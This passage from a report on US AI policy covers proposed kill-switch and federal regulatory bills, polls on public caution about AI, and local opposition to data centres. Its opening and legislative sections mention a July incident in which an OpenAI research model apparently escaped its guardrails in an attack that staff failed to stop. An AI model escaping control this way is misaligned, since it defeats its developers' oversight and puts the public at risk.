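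Members of Congress reacted more directly to the July incident. According to Platformer's *Congress proposes an AI kill switch*, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a 15-page AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu said it addressed models that had escaped their guardrails or had too few of them. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #179 Part 2* that a day earlier, the secretary of state had reportedly told American diplomats to play down talk of a kill switch in American technology. Foreign customers might worry about who controls the switch.

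Three broader proposals were pending in Congress in early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Sponsor | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
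| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | One Republican backer so far | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for unintended actions by models; possible limits on how fast abilities grow |

Requiring approval before release would not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of it. Evaluators inside the company would have had a better chance of stopping it, though OpenAI's own staff missed several warnings. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start, a long time if progress is accelerating.

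### What the public fears

Polls show that Americans want caution on AI, but the wording of the questions often obscures what they are cautious about. The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025 and reported the results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI*. Sixty-four per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. The 64 per cent includes both people who would accept superintelligence under strict conditions and people who want to ban it. The institute campaigns for a ban, so it had an interest in the larger, combined figure.

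Gallup's *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025) has a similar problem, because one question covered both AI safety and data security. Eighty per cent of more than 3,000 adults wanted the government to keep rules for them, even if AI developed more slowly. Someone who feared only for their medical records could give the same answer as someone who feared extinction. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which is chaired by Eric Schmidt, one of Hendrycks's co-authors.

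*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that support for regulation does not depend much on pessimism about AI. For the report, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts in the second half of 2024. Fifty-six per cent of the experts expected AI to benefit the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public, but more than half of each group feared that the government would regulate AI too little.

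**Opposition to data centres** is easier to interpret, because neighbours usually state their objections at planning meetings. In a 2025 poll for the news site Heatmap, 44 per cent of respondents said they would welcome a data centre near them. Data Center Watch, which tracks local campaigns, estimated in the same year that opposition had blocked or delayed projects worth $64 billion. The company behind Data Center Watch sells AI security services, so it may gain if developers take local opposition seriously. Its list of common complaints includes electricity bills, water use, noise and falling property values, but little about the dangers of AI itself.

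Loudoun County in Virginia has the world's densest concentration of data centres. In March 2025 its supervisors ended the automatic right to build them in parts of the county, and the county has since voted to pause applications for new ones. Local people have mostly complained about power lines, noise and large buildings close to homes.

A developer could meet most of the objections recorded in these campaigns by building a quieter site far from any town, with its own supply of water and electricity, but this would not reassure someone who feared what the cluster might produce. Residents whose main fear was superintelligence would probably object much more strongly to a frontier training cluster than to a data centre that stores bank records, and would care little about its distance from their houses. Some opponents may hold both kinds of concern, and a campaign over power bills can attract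 people who dislike AI for other reasons.
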